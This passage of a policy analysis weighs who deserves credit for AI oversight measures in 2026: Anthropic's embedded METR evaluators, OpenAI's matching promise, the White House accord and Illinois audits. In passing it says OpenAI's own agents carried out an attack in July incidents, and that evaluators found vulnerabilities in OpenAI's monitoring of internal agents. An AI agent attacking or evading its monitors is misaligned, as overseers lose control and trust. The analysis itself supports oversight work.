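Expected regulation explains less of the offer. Amodei asked governments to make other developers match it, which a company trying to prevent a law would be unlikely to do. However, a company that had decided to accept scrutiny anyway might want its competitors to face the same scrutiny. The offer may also have influenced regulation. On 18 September, six days after Anthropic's announcement, Newsom issued an order that sped up the two new laws and raised the possibility of placing state-credentialed verifiers on site at frontier companies. His staff may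 have taken the idea of on-site verifiers from Amodei, or from bank supervision, as Amodei had.

The share listing is the hardest explanation to test. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* mentions that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a possible public offering. Outside evaluators might reassure investors, but a call to slow AI development might alarm them. Documents from the listing may eventually provide more evidence.

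Sam Altman promised on the same day that OpenAI would match the offer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussions at OpenAI in recent weeks. That is consistent with the attack having prompted both companies, since OpenAI's own agents had carried it out. But the promise used Amodei's formula and came right after his essay, so Anthropic probably determined its wording and date. The attack may explain why OpenAI was ready to agree.

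### Who gets credit for the White House accord

The controls in the White House accord of 29 September include an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to Crowell & Moring. Although a government organised the accord, it is voluntary and so belongs with voluntary testing.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators and that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". He did not claim that one caused the other. Anthropic's commitment could have influenced the accord, since it came first and Anthropic was a signatory. But officials had their own reasons to act after the summer's incidents, and the president may have preferred a pledge that he called "self-policing" to the laws others were demanding. No drafts or accounts of the negotiations are public, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed the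 auditor clause.

Anthropic made its September commitment 17 days before it signed the accord, so the accord cannot explain Anthropic's arrangement with METR. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that work had begun, mentions both the commitment and the accord.

### What would have happened without each actor

These estimates are judgements, and most of them could move by several months if someone published internal plans.

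| Without | Likely result |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals in 2023 | Outsiders still test GPT-4, but tests for self-replication arrive perhaps a year later |
| The British government in 2023–24 | The first pre-release government test comes three to twelve months later |
| The July 2026 incidents | Anthropic offers in-house access six to eighteen months later |
| Anthropic's September offer | OpenAI makes a similar promise several months later, probably with narrower access |
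| METR in 2026 | Another evaluator starts inside Anthropic a few months later and knows the company less well |
| Illinois's legislators | No state requires yearly audits in 2028, and another follows a year or more later, if at all |
| The accord | Large developers hire outside auditors up to a year later |

The estimate for the accord compares two deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Illinois's audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and will probably cover most of the same companies. If the companies meet the accord's deadline, the accord will have brought in auditors about a year earlier than Illinois's requirement. The comparison is rough because the accord's auditor is to monitor model safety, while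 Illinois's will check compliance with a framework.

METR's low score in this table may understate its contribution. If only Anthropic could let evaluators in and either of two evaluators could have done the work, Anthropic's Shapley share would be two-thirds and each evaluator's one-sixth. These shares reflect Anthropic's power to refuse access but don't account for the terms of access, where METR seems to have mattered more.

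### What the evaluators can do in practice

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story of 15 October, describes the terms of this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

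Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

METR's bargaining may have influenced the terms. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, a day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions. The final terms partly meet these proposals. But Reuters based its account of the talks on unnamed people, and METR's public proposal probably came too late to change an agreement that was nearly finished.

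*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic's staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine, but that rule does not address social ties. Funding is less of a concern, since METR reported in August that it had commitments of about $71 million.

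The strongest of the three points is that Anthropic could revoke the access. Nolan's headline calls it permanent, but it lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps its promise. "No meaningful check" is still an overstatement, because METR has already published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and people would notice if the arrangement ended. The evidence supports credit for opening the company to scrutiny, but not yet for anything the scrutiny has prevented.

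Amodei has since asked for the arrangement to become law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his proposal of 30 November would require embedded evaluators and independent tests and let the government block unsafe models. Critics quoted there want a ban on superintelligent AI instead. If Congress adopted the proposal, legislators would deserve credit for making the access mandatory, and Anthropic would have a strong claim to credit for the idea of embedded evaluators.

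thezvi reads OpenAI's November agreements as giving outsiders less access than Altman promised. METR lists one substantial result. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. By 3 December, the accord's signatories had produced only deadlines.

### A model attribution statement

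This statement covers events up to 3 December 2026. "Weak" marks a line that one new document could overturn.

| Safeguard | Attribution | Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing, to 2025 | OpenAI was an early adopter, and ARC Evals introduced tests for self-replication | High | Strong |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic is the leading actor, and would probably have acted later without the July incidents | Fairly high | Moderate |
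| Terms of METR's access | METR helped to secure the right to publish | Low | Weak |
| OpenAI's matching promise | Anthropic shaped its wording and date, and OpenAI's own incident made it readier to agree | Moderate | Moderate on wording, weak on motive |
| Government testing, 2023–24 | The British government led, and the US government followed within months | Fairly high | Moderate |
| US testing framework, 2026 | No leading actor established, with Mythos the likely prompt | Low | Weak |
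| Yearly audits in Illinois | Illinois's legislators and governor created the duty | High | Strong |
| Origin of the audit clause | Probably California's earlier bills, perhaps through the Secure AI Project | Low | Weak |
| The White House accord's auditor | No leading actor established, and no proof yet that companies have complied | Low | Weak |
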